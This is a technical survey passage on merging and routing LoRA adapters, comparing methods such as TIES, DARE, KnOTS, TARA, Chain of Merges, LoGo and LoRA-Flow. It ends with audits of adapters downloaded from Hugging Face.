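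DARE sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, the support adapter's 0.8 becomes 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.8. In a large matrix, each output adds up thousands of entries, so the random errors partly cancel. Sparse updates are also less likely to change the same entries. Researchers often apply DARE first and then choose signs as in TIES.

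Task arithmetic also allows subtraction. To make a model less rude, a developer can train an adapter on rude text and use W₀ − λΔW. Detaching the adapter only restores the base weights, while subtracting it changes them in the opposite direction. This may not have the opposite effect on behaviour. Suppose a ReLU receives −0.5 in the base model and the adapter adds 1, which raises the output from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting the adapter makes the input −1.5, and the output stays at 0. Subtraction also removes whatever else the adapter learned from the rude text, such as informal grammar, so the developer has to test for side effects.

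TIES, DARE and MagMax do not use the fact that a LoRA update is a product of two thin matrices, and they can destroy its low rank. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix of ones has rank one, but if DARE drops the two off-diagonal entries, the result has rank two. For a real weight matrix, the merged update may need as much storage as the matrix itself, and the developer could then no longer swap it as a small adapter.

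### Results on one shared set of adapters

Much of the evidence comes from eight rank-16 LoRA adapters that Stoica and colleagues, who developed the merging method KnOTS, trained and released for a small version of CLIP. Each adapter classifies one kind of image, such as car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs or handwritten digits. Three later papers merged the same adapters: *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025), *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) and *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

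Task arithmetic barely improves on the base model here. According to Buzzega and colleagues, the base model averages 48.1% accuracy on the eight datasets and the separate adapters average 84.0%. Task arithmetic reaches 51.4%, a gain only 9% as large as that of the separate adapters. TIES reaches 51.6%, and DARE with TIES reaches 51.7%. Normalised accuracy makes these results look much better than they are, because the base model already scores 60.6% on that scale, while task arithmetic scores 63.9%.

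Merging works far better on six language datasets with similar questions, mostly about whether one text follows from another. With adapters for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the base model scores 47.4%, the separate adapters 92.5% and task arithmetic 83.5%, so merging keeps 80% of the improvement. How much a merge keeps therefore depends heavily on which tasks go into it, and the language result gives a firm little reason to expect the same from adapters for unrelated jobs.

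The choice of λ probably explains part of the weak image result. Suppose N updates have the same norm and every pair has cosine similarity c. The norm of their sum is √(N + N(N − 1)c) times the norm of one. For eight perpendicular updates (c = 0), this is √8 ≈ 2.8. Multiplying by λ = 0.35 brings the sum back to the size of one adapter, but each adapter acts at only 35% of its strength. A larger λ would strengthen each adapter but move the model further from the base weights than any single adapter did. Jeong and colleagues use λ = 0.3, following Ilharco and colleagues, when they analyse such a merge.

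The three papers don't always agree on how well a given method works, even with the same eight adapters:

| Normalised accuracy, % | Jeong and colleagues | Buzzega and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.8 | 63.9 | – |
| TIES | 64.9 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 68.0 | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| Iso-C | 73.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| RegMean | 60.9 | 73.3 | – |

Iso-C evens out the strengths of the directions in the summed update, and RegMean fits each merged layer to the outputs of the separate layers. RegMean's 12-point gap is larger than most improvements that papers in this field report. RegMean needs example inputs. Jeong and colleagues gave it small samples, while Buzzega and colleagues gave it the full training sets. But sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Buzzega and colleagues still measured 72.8% with 500 images per task.

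Merging results also vary between sets of adapters trained on the same language datasets. Task arithmetic keeps 90.3% of the separate adapters' accuracy in Buzzega and colleagues' test and 74.6% in Jeong and colleagues'. The adapters evidently differ, since on SciTail, one of the six datasets, the separate adapter scores 87.3% in Jeong and colleagues' paper and 96.5% in He and colleagues'. A ranking of merging methods based on one set of adapters may therefore not hold for another set trained on the same data.

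### Methods that use the structure of LoRA

KnOTS rewrites the updates in shared coordinates before it merges them. It places the matrices side by side and applies a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by strength:

[ΔW₁, ΔW₂, …] = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are output directions that all the adapters share. V divides into one block per adapter, and each block describes how that adapter's inputs feed the shared directions. KnOTS then applies TIES or another rule to these blocks and multiplies the result by U and Σ. A sign conflict now means two adapters push in opposite ways along the same output direction, which is more meaningful than a conflict at one entry of a matrix. In the table, KnOTS raises the TIES score by three or four points in two of the papers and by half a point in the third.

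LoRA-LEGO splits each adapter into rank-one parts, each pairing a row of A with the matching column of B. It clusters similar parts from all the adapters and builds a new adapter from the cluster centres, so the number of clusters sets the rank. In its developers' experiment on nine language tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, it averaged 62.2%, compared with 56.8% for adding the updates with equal weights. Jeong and colleagues did not reproduce this advantage when they reimplemented the method on the eight image adapters, where it got 62.9% normalised accuracy, slightly below task arithmetic.

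Jeong and colleagues argue that a good merge must do two things: keep the many directions in which the adapters act, and allow for the fact that some directions affect the loss much more than others. They measure the first with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the matrix's squared norm that lies along its kth direction. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the squared norm and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. For the second requirement, they compute how much each task's loss changes for a small step along each LoRA direction, and find that a few directions dominate.

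Their method, TARA, therefore learns a separate coefficient for every direction. One version uses the rank-one parts of the original adapters, and the other uses shared directions from an SVD like the one in KnOTS. TARA learns without labels by adjusting the coefficients to make the model's predictions on each task more confident. The user can also favor some tasks over others. On the image adapters, the SVD version keeps 76.3% of the accuracy that the adapters reach separately, compared with 73.6% for Iso-C, the best earlier method that Jeong and colleagues tested.

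TARA has the highest average on the six language adapters, 80.3%, but does little better than guessing on SNLI. The merged model keeps 41.4% of the separate adapter's accuracy on that task, so it gets about 38% correct, while guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. Task arithmetic does just as badly on SNLI. But on MNLI, a similar dataset, task arithmetic keeps 67.3% and TARA only 46.8%. AdaMerging, an earlier method that also trains for confidence, keeps 47.5%. TARA and AdaMerging may do worse on MNLI because confident answers can be wrong.

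### Merging into an adapter of the original rank

Most of these methods produce an update whose rank is too high for an ordinary adapter. An exact sum of eight rank-16 adapters can have rank 128, and the entry-by-entry rules can produce an even higher rank. The usual remedy is to keep only the 16 strongest directions after merging. He and colleagues show that this can undo the benefit of a good merge. On the image adapters, Iso-C falls from 75.9% to 65.7%, and TIES in a shared coordinate system called CoreSpace falls from 67.7% to 65.3%.

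The 16 strongest directions may not be the most useful, because an adapter with a large update can supply most of them and leave little room for an adapter that achieved its effect with a small one. He and colleagues therefore compress the updates before merging them. They first rescale the updates to similar sizes and find 16 shared input directions, V, and 16 shared output directions, U, that together reconstruct all the rescaled updates as closely as possible. They then convert each original update, ΔW, into a 16 by 16 matrix, UᵀΔW V. Finally, they merge these small matrices with an existing rule and multiply the result by U on the left and Vᵀ on the right to get an update of rank 16 at most.

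With DARE and TIES as the merging rule, this method scores 70.7% on the image adapters, compared with 65.9% for the best method that merges first. Simply taking the shared directions from one SVD of the rescaled updates gives 69.0%, so most of the gain comes from the order of the steps and the rescaling. On the language adapters, the score is 95.6%, higher than any uncompressed merge in the comparison. He and colleagues suggest that the shared directions leave out noise specific to single adapters.

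For the image adapters, though, the compressed merge is still five points below uncompressed Iso-C. If the adapters' useful directions are different, no single rank-16 adapter can hold them all, but a developer can choose a higher rank. The method from He and colleagues kept improving up to rank 64.

### Preparing adapters for merging during training

Some methods try to prevent interference through how the adapters are trained. OSRM sets the matrix A before training so that A responds weakly to the other tasks' inputs, which approximates the condition A₂h ≈ 0 discussed earlier. This requires sample inputs from the other tasks, so the developer must know in advance which adapters will be combined. LoRI does not need these samples. It freezes A at random values and trains only a small subset of the entries in B, with a different subset for each task. Random directions in a large space are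 nearly perpendicular, so the adapters rarely respond to the same input directions, though their outputs can still mix in later layers.

*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CoTo, a training schedule that switches each layer's part of the adapter on at random. The probability that a layer's part is on rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of the steps and then stays at 1. Each layer therefore has to be useful without relying on all the others. In ordinary LoRA training, the upper layers tend to account for most of the adapter's contribution. On one image task, the top four of twelve layers accounted for 69% of it.

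The best-known CoTo result concerns two adapters trained for the same task from different random starting points. Zhuang and colleagues tested the model at points along a straight line between the two adapters' parameters. At the midpoint, CoTo adapters averaged 79% accuracy over eight commonsense reasoning tasks, while ordinary LoRA adapters averaged 39%. Two solutions to one task can therefore be compatible, but this experiment did not test adapters for different tasks.

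The size of the difference also depends on how the midpoint is computed. Zhuang and colleagues averaged A and B separately, so the drop to 39% may come largely from the resulting cross terms. Their test on merging different tasks supports this reading:

| Average accuracy over nine language tasks, % | Ordinary LoRA | CoTo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, averaging A and B separately | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, averaging the products BA | 56.8 | 56.7 |
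| LLaMA-2-13B, averaging A and B separately | 49.9 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, averaging the products BA | 69.4 | 67.1 |

CoTo greatly improves the results of averaging adapters' factors but doesn't improve the results of averaging their products. On the larger model, ordinary adapters merged by averaging their products scored higher than CoTo adapters merged either way. CoTo also improved LoRA-LEGO, by 5.0 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Zhuang and colleagues copied the ordinary LoRA scores from the LoRA-LEGO paper instead of retraining those adapters.

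### Why LoRA adapters seem harder to merge than full fine-tunes

Task arithmetic recovers 9% of the improvement from the eight image adapters. It recovers 50% from eight copies of the same CLIP model fully fine-tuned on the same datasets, based on Buzzega and colleagues' figures. The comparison is only suggestive, because different research groups trained the two sets, and the LoRA adapters changed only the attention matrices, whereas full fine-tuning changed every weight.

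Buzzega and colleagues' explanation is that LoRA allows changes in only a few directions, so different tasks may use the same dominant directions of the base model and interfere there. They add that errors from this interference in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

Their method, Chain of Merges, addresses the second part, the growth of errors through the layers. It builds on RegMean, which chooses each merged matrix W_M to minimise

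Σᵢ ‖W_M Xᵢ − Wᵢ Xᵢ‖²

Here Wᵢ is the matrix with adapter i merged in, and Xᵢ holds the vectors that reach the layer when the model with only adapter i processes that task's inputs. The merged layer imitates each separate layer on inputs from that layer's own task. But merging the first layer changes the vectors that reach the second, so they no longer match Xᵢ. Chain of Merges recomputes Xᵢ after every layer, using the layers merged so far. It also gives more weight to tasks whose vectors are highly redundant, which Buzzega and colleagues take as a sign that a task is far from what the base model already does well.

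On the image adapters, the layer-by-layer fit alone scores 74.3%. Recomputing the vectors raises the score to 85.8%, and adding the task weights raises it to 92.7%, or 78.4% in absolute accuracy. On the language adapters, recomputing the vectors raises the score from 97.5% to 99.8%, and adding the task weights does not raise it further.

These results confirm that errors pass from layer to layer, but they do not show that LoRA makes the problem worse. Buzzega and colleagues point out that Chain of Merges beats RegMean by more on LoRA adapters than on full fine-tunes. However, RegMean also loses more accuracy on LoRA adapters, so there is more to regain. On the smaller CLIP model, Chain of Merges recovers 73% of that loss for LoRA and 58% for full fine-tuning, but on the larger model it recovers 49% for LoRA and 62% for full fine-tuning.

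The first part of the explanation, that the adapters are concentrated in the same directions, fits poorly with the other papers. Jeong and colleagues collected the rank-one parts of all the image adapters and found that their joint effective rank was about 70% of the sum of the separate ones. If the adapters shared most of their directions, the figure would be much lower. Jeong and colleagues conclude, contrary to Buzzega and colleagues, that LoRA adapters for different tasks are poorly aligned. Results from He and colleagues also suggest that the image adapters need many directions, since limiting their merge to 16 lowers Iso-C's score by ten points.

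A narrower version of the explanation could still be right. The inner product of two rank-one updates is

⟨b₁a₁ᵀ, b₂a₂ᵀ⟩ = (b₁ · b₂)(a₁ · a₂)

It is zero whenever the input directions a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, even if both adapters write to the same output direction. Such a pair counts as two independent directions in Jeong and colleagues' measure, yet the adapters can cancel each other on an input that activates both. Testing this would require measuring the overlap of input directions and of output directions separately, on adapters and full fine-tunes trained on the same data and layers.

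### Tuning and scoring on the same tasks

Nearly all the scores in these experiments depend on having data from every task. All three papers on the shared image adapters choose settings such as λ using held-out examples from the datasets they later score. TARA also learns its coefficients from unlabelled inputs for each task, and Chain of Merges uses 500 examples per task to compute its activations. Someone who downloads two adapters may have no such data for either.

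Buzzega and colleagues tested how much their method, Chain of Merges, depends on data. About 100 examples per task gave nearly the full benefit. When they replaced the real images with 500 generated ones per task, for both calibration and tuning, the method still led the strongest competitor by 7.4 points, compared with more than 16 points with real images.

Further training on the same examples, with 500 labelled images per task, improved the best competing merge by 19.0 points and Chain of Merges by 2.2. The competing merge's gain is about as large as Chain of Merges' original lead, so a developer with that many labelled examples may do as well with a simple merge and a little training. Chain of Merges uses the labels only to balance its sample, so it still has an advantage when labels are scarce.

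The standard test also makes the task easier by limiting the merged model to the current dataset's labels. For an image of a traffic sign, every option is a type of traffic sign, so the model cannot answer "sports car". Jeong and colleagues ran a harder test in which the model chose from the labels of all eight datasets. Task arithmetic reached 43.5% accuracy, and the better version of TARA reached 51.1%. The harder test is closer to the situation of the firm that wants one assistant for customers and engineers, since nobody will tell the assistant which kind of request is coming.

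In another test, Jeong and colleagues merged six of the image adapters and scored the result on the two datasets whose adapters they had left out. TARA's SVD version reached 57.5% of the missing adapters' accuracy on one pair of datasets and 58.1% on another, ahead of every other method tested. But the comparison has no score for the base model, so it is unclear whether merging helped or harmed performance on tasks the merged adapters weren't trained for.

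### Merging adapters that a network generates

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Two recent ones, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, take a document as input and produce a LoRA adapter in a single pass, so the base model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. A system that processes many documents this way would accumulate many adapters. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine these adapters into one.

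Generated adapters resemble each other far more than trained ones do. When Yang and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each passage in the ordinary way, the average cosine similarity between adapters was between 0.001 and 0.025. It was 0.14 for adapters generated by Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for those generated by SHINE. The low similarity between trained adapters is further evidence against the idea that LoRA forces different updates into the same directions, although these adapters were trained on different passages, not different tasks.

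Because the adapters are similar, their plain sum is much larger than any one of them. By the norm formula above, the sum of five SHINE adapters is about 4.8 times as large as one, and so is the sum of ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters. At that size both models fail completely, as the table shows. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Documents merged | Doc-to-LoRA, plain sum | Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | SHINE, plain sum | SHINE, Latent Merger |
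|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (no merging) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Two | 30.9 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 50.2 |
| Five | 22.9 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| Ten | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Latent Merger combines the documents at an earlier stage. Each hypernetwork first turns a document into intermediate vectors, called latents, and then converts these into A and B. Yang and colleagues average the latents of all the documents and add a correction from a small trained network. The hypernetwork then converts the result into one adapter of the usual rank. They trained the small network on groups of two to five passages to reproduce the answers that the separate adapters gave.

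Latent Merger clearly outperforms simpler methods for SHINE, but its advantage for Doc-to-LoRA is small. With five documents, averaging SHINE's latents without the correction scores 30.6, about nine points below Latent Merger. (A second comparison in the paper gives Latent Merger slightly higher SHINE scores, 40.6 for five documents and 32.3 for ten.) With two documents, averaging Doc-to-LoRA's updates and then compressing the average gives a score of 48.5, and its margin of error overlaps with Latent Merger's. With ten documents, even the best method loses more than two thirds of Doc-to-LoRA's score. The main results include no score for the base model without an adapter, so some of the remaining 21 points may come from information already in the base model.

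Yang and colleagues also tested questions that require facts from two documents, which the theoretical result in *Position* suggests merging will fail on. Accuracy was 36% when they averaged Doc-to-LoRA's latents, and the correction trained on single-document questions did not improve it. Accuracy rose to 42% only after they trained the correction on a mixture that included two-document questions. The teacher for this training was a base model with both documents in its prompt.

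## Experiments on choosing among adapters for each input

A fixed merge applies the same mixture of adapters to every request. The software firm could instead keep its adapters separate and use a router, a rule for choosing which adapters to apply to each request and how strongly. Some routers make a separate selection for each token or image region.

### Two ways to pick adapters

In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) describe LoGo, a router that needs no training and no examples of the adapters' tasks. For each of three base models with seven or eight billion weights, they trained 260 adapters on different tasks from the public Flan-v2 collection.

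LoGo first runs the prompt through the model once with all 260 adapters attached. In the last layer, it takes the vector h for the prompt's last token and computes what each adapter i adds to the output of one attention matrix:

oᵢ = ΔWᵢh

The length of oᵢ is the adapter's score, sᵢ. LoGo keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and weights each in proportion to its score:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀)

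If LoGo kept only three adapters, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, their weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model then generates the whole answer with these weights. A second version of LoGo gives an adapter a higher score when its entropy is lower, which means oᵢ is concentrated in a few entries.

LoGo relies on adapters responding more strongly to inputs that resemble their training data. Lee and colleagues found that adapters for related tasks tended to respond strongly to each other's inputs. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it shows only that a small contribution can't change the model's error much. A large contribution may either increase or reduce the error.

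The first pass takes about 0.005 seconds per adapter, or roughly 1.3 seconds for all 260, compared with 0.06 seconds for a pass without adapters. The extra time matters little for a long answer but a lot for a one-word answer.

A router can also choose adapters by comparing the prompt with examples of their training data. In *LoraRetriever*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) use an embedding model to turn about 20 examples from each adapter's training data into vectors, then average them to represent the adapter. For each prompt, the router picks the three adapters whose vectors are most similar to the prompt's. Zhao and colleagues trained the embedding model on 40% of their 48 tasks. It ranked the matching adapter first for 63% of prompts and in the top three for 89%. The method needs examples of each adapter's training data, which people who share adapters often don't provide, as *Effective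 LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) points out.

### Gains over fixed merging

Lee and colleagues compared both routers with two methods that use one merged adapter for each task. LoRAHub learned its merge coefficients from five labelled examples, and AdapterSoup averaged adapters whose training data resembled the task. Every method combined 20 adapters. The table gives average scores on Llama-3.1-8B. Each category has its own measure, from 0 to 100.

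| | Base model | LoRAHub | AdapterSoup | LoraRetriever | LoGo, length | LoGo, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 27.3 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 40.4 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.6 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Answering questions from memory | 40.4 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 34.0 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 35.9 | 37.2 |

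LoGo beats LoRAHub in every category, by up to 8.6 points, but LoRAHub is a weak baseline here, scoring below the base model in four of the five categories. The entropy version of LoGo beats AdapterSoup in two categories by less than two points, ties it in one and trails it in two. On Qwen-2.5-7B, AdapterSoup and the routers are within 1.4 points of each other in every category. On the third model, from DeepSeek, LoGo trails AdapterSoup by at least 6.7 points in answering questions from memory.

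LoGo did worse when a competing group tested it. In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used the 48 adapters that Zhao and colleagues had released. On Llama-2-7B, the two versions of LoGo averaged 44.1 and 46.0, compared with 49.3 for LoRAHub, 52.1 for LoraRetriever and 58.2 for always using the matching adapter. On the 13-billion-weight model, LoGo and LoRAHub were about equal. D Souza and colleagues argue that the direction of an adapter's response matters more than its size. Their router picks the adapters whose response to the prompt points the same way as their average response to their training data. It averaged 50.2 on the smaller model and 56.9 on the larger.

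The fixed merges in these comparisons are also unreliable baselines. LoRAHub scored 10.5% on judging whether one text follows from another in Zhao and colleagues' test and 57.9% in D Souza and colleagues' test, even though both used the same base model and the same collection of adapters. A router's gain over fixed merging depends heavily on how well the researchers set up the fixed merge.

### Weights that change from token to token

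Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Flow*, studied tasks that need two adapters at once, such as solving a mathematics problem written in Chinese. They combined an adapter for chatting in Chinese, Russian or Spanish with one for mathematics or code in English. A small trained component, the gate, sets the two weights afresh for every token in every layer l:

wˡ = softmax(Gˡxˡ) + bˡ

Here xˡ is the vector that enters the layer, and the softmax produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues train G and b on 200 examples of the combined task. For two adapters on Llama-2-7B, the gates have 0.26 million weights in total, compared with 117 million in one adapter.

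| Average over three languages, % solved | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Language adapter alone | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| Mathematics or code adapter alone | 33.6 | 21.1 |
| Both, equal fixed weights | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Both, LoRAHub | 28.7 | 20.3 |
| Both, LoRA-Flow | 37.6 | 22.6 |

Adding the language adapter at equal weights lowers the mathematics adapter's score by almost 20 points, while combining the two with LoRA-Flow scores four points higher than the mathematics adapter alone. On the Chinese problems, fine-tuning the mathematics adapter on the same 200 examples that LoRA-Flow used gave 27.6%, compared with 33.2% for LoRA-Flow, so the extra examples alone do not explain the gain. In one worked solution, LoRA-Flow gave the Chinese adapter less weight in the passages that were mostly arithmetic.

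The table does not isolate the benefit of changing the weights at each token. Equal weights halve the strength of both adapters, and LoRAHub combines the A and B matrices separately, which creates the cross terms described earlier. A fairer baseline would learn one fixed pair of weights for the products BA from the same 200 examples. LoRA-Flow's advantage may also shrink on larger models. On Llama-2-13B, it solved 41.2% of the Chinese mathematics problems, and LoRAHub solved 40.0%.

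### Whether weighting by input reduces interference

Lee and colleagues argue that LoGo is less susceptible to interference because the updates have low rank, unrelated adapters receive almost no weight, and LoGo combines the adapters' outputs instead of permanently merging their parameters. Low rank gives little protection, since even a rank-one update can ruin a model. Within a single answer, combining outputs is equivalent to an ordinary merge of the 20 adapters, because LoGo fixes each adapter's weight after the first pass and the updates add exactly at each matrix.

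D Souza and colleagues note the same equivalence for their own router. The equivalence also explains why two experiments seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues scored 63.5% on language-understanding tasks when they averaged three adapters' outputs and 51.5% when they averaged the adapters' parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues found little difference between combining outputs and merging updates. Zhao and colleagues' formula averages the A and B matrices separately, which produces cross terms that account for the 12-point loss.

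Lee and colleagues' direct evidence for the remaining claim, about weighting, is that about 16% of pairs among the 20 adapters LoGo selected had outputs that pushed in partly opposite directions. This figure has no comparison group. It is quite possible that 20 adapters picked at random would conflict just as rarely, because all 260 adapters learned from similarly formatted instructions. In that case, LoGo's selection wouldn't explain the low rate. The figure also doesn't measure performance, and outputs that agree at one layer can still interfere later, as in the ReLU example.

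A proper test would measure how much a relevant adapter's performance falls when it is combined with others, both with fixed weights and with input-dependent weights. If the losses were equally large, the claim would be wrong. Lee and colleagues' other experiments provide partial evidence. Weighting the selected adapters equally lowered the score in all five categories, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, so the weighting does help. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the highest-scoring adapter alone reached 43.3%, five points more than the weighted mixture of 20.

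Some of that loss may come from dilution. The 20 weights add up to 1, so the best adapter acts at only a fraction of its full strength. Separating dilution from interference would require keeping that adapter at full strength while adding the others.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger loss on a reading task that requires common sense. With Llama-2-7B, the top-ranked adapter alone scored 69.0%, while the average of the top three adapters scored 46.0%. With the 13-billion-weight model, the scores were 80.0% and 78.0%. But on a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, averaging three adapters raised the smaller model's score from 50.0% to 63.0%. Choosing adapters for each input can therefore reduce interference, but does not reliably prevent it.

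### Interference that shows in pictures

Interference between adapters is visible in generated images. These experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. A user can train an adapter on a few photographs of one thing, such as a particular dog, and tie it to a rare word such as "xlo", so that the prompt "xlo dog" produces that dog. When an adapter for the user's vase and another for the user's candle are both active, the picture may contain a different vase (a missing identity) or a vase with the candle's colours (feature leakage).

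In *TARA*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues traced missing identities to the marker token that opens every prompt. They measured how much each adapter changed each token in the matrices through which the prompt steers the image. The adapters had little effect on their own rare words and mostly changed the marker. This works well for one adapter, but when two are active, both change the marker's vector and disrupt each other. According to Peng and colleagues, leakage occurs because the rare word's attention spreads across the whole image, including areas that belong to other objects.

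Peng and colleagues' method, Token-Aware LoRA (TARA), sets each adapter's output in these matrices to zero for every token except the adapter's own rare word, during both training and use. An extra training term steers the rare word's attention toward the area that the ordinary word, such as "dog", attends to. The method is unrelated to Jeong and colleagues' TARA, which merges language and image-classification adapters.

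Peng and colleagues measured interference by scoring how similar generated pictures of one object were to photographs of it, before and after they added a second adapter. A perfect match scores 1. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 0.440 to 0.333 with ordinary adapters, but only from 0.489 to 0.485 with token-aware ones.

When the prompt asked for two objects, the token-aware adapters scored 0.431 and the ordinary ones 0.294. With four objects, the scores were 0.335 and 0.253. Most of the gain came from the mask, which by itself raised the average score over two to four objects from 0.277 to 0.374. The extra training term brought it to 0.384. Pictures matched the wording of the prompt slightly less well. Adapters with random orthogonal A matrices reached 0.342, so orthogonality helped, but less than keeping the adapters on separate tokens.

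Part of the decline from two objects to four may come from how the pictures are scored. Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, point out that comparing a whole picture with photographs of one object penalises the picture for containing anything else. They cut out each object before scoring it.

W-Switch and W-Composite work with existing adapters, whereas Token-Aware LoRA requires new training. Both methods estimate how important each adapter is to the prompt, for example by deleting the adapter's trigger words and measuring how far the prompt's embedding moves. W-Switch activates a single adapter at each step and gives more important adapters more steps. In a cycle of ten steps, two adapters with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 get seven and three steps. The last five steps go to the adapter for a person, if there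 is one, because facial details form late. W-Composite runs all the adapters at every step and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

The measured gains from W-Switch are small. A face scored 55.1 for similarity to the real person when only that person's adapter was active. With five adapters, the score was 50.9 when they took equal turns and 52.7 with W-Switch. But 16 people who compared the pictures preferred W-Switch in 47% of trials, and no other method was preferred in more than 19%.

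Routing can also follow the regions of an image. *MORE* (2026) merges all the adapters in a pool once, then routes parts of the result to different tokens at each step to keep each identity in its own region. It reports better results than routing the original adapters.

### What an audit has to cover

A fixed merge is one set of weights, which the firm can test like any other model. A router that mixes adapters may use a different merge for each request, even when the task is the same. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts that asked the model to sort words alphabetically, one with four words and one with thirteen. Only two of the top five adapters were the same for both, so testing the model on the first prompt would not test the merge used for the second.

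An audit must therefore also cover the selection rule. Under LoGo's rule, a contributor could get an adapter selected for almost every request by multiplying its B matrix by ten, which makes its response to any given vector ten times as long. If all 20 selected adapters would otherwise have equal scores, the rescaled adapter's weight would rise from 5% to 34%, and this weight would multiply an update that is also ten times as large. Lee and colleagues tested LoGo with poorly trained adapters, which it tended to avoid, and with adapters of different ranks, but did not report a test with rescaled or malicious ones. D Souza and colleagues' router ignores response size when selecting adapters, but a rescaled adapter would still act more strongly once selected.

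The audit also depends on which other adapters are available. Adding a new adapter can push an old one out of the top 20 and change the weights of the rest, even if the old adapters are unchanged. With LoRA-Flow, the mixture can change mid-sentence. The constant b in its gate also allows negative weights, so the model may subtract an adapter that the firm has tested only by adding it.

The firm could simplify the audit by having the router choose one adapter per request and apply it at full strength. Every answer would then come from the base model with a single adapter, and the firm could log which one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this lowered scores on language-understanding tasks by about one point when the matching adapter was available and by about four points when it was not. But their router ranked the matching adapter first for only 63% of prompts, so the firm would still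 have to test the coding adapter on customers' questions and the support adapter on code.

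## Studies of adapters found on public repositories

In most of the merging and routing experiments, researchers knew each adapter's base model and task, but someone who downloads an adapter has to rely on the uploader's description. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. Some of them do nothing, and some don't fit the model they are offered for.

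### Two checks before merging

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks for any downloaded adapter. The first is to compare the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model the user wants to attach it to. The names must match exactly, because an adapter can load on the wrong model without an error. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for example, share an architecture, so an adapter for one loads on the other.

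The second check computes the norm of the weight update across all the matrices the adapter modifies, and rejects the adapter if the norm is 1.0 or less. Aharon and colleagues measure the product (α/r)BA rather than A and B separately, because multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten changes the size of both but leaves the update unchanged.

The limit of 1.0 is somewhat arbitrary. Aharon and colleagues write that any limit from 0.1 to 1.5 would have led to the same decisions, but one adapter they accepted has a norm of 1.07, so a limit of 1.5 would have excluded it. That adapter lowers the model's score on a mathematics test by 5.3 points when used alone. An adapter with a norm slightly below 1.0 could also have a real effect, and the check would wrongly reject it as inactive.

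Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for two base models and checked 40 chosen at random from each set of results. Only 6 of the 80 (7.5%) passed.

| Number of adapters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 40 | 40 |
| Loaded without error | 35 | 27 |
| Named a different base model | 15 | 26 |
| Update too small | 10 | 1 |
| Passed | 6 | 0 |

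The counts in the Llama column don't add up. If 15 of the 35 adapters named another base and 10 had too small an update, at least 10 should have passed. The four unaccounted for may have failed for another reason, such as a configuration file that names no base model.

The 92.5% figure estimates how often a user who picks an adapter from the search results without looking further would get an unsuitable one. It does not measure how many public adapters are broken. As Aharon and colleagues acknowledge, a search for "mistral 7b" also finds adapters for versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the model, which may work well on their own bases. An exact comparison of names could also reject good adapters, because people upload identical copies of a base model under different names. In similar samples for three other base models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen, between 7.5% and 12.5% of adapters passed.

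### Two adapters that failed

While choosing adapters to merge on Llama 3.1, Aharon and colleagues found two that failed the checks. One, offered as a coding adapter, has a norm of 0.02. Attaching it changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point on every benchmark they tried. On each of ten short prompts, the most likely next token was the same with and without the adapter. LoRA training starts with B at zero, so an update this small may mean the adapter hardly trained.

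The other adapter has a norm of about 46. Its Hugging Face page describes it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file lists Llama 3 as the base, and its name, Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA, also suggests Llama 3.

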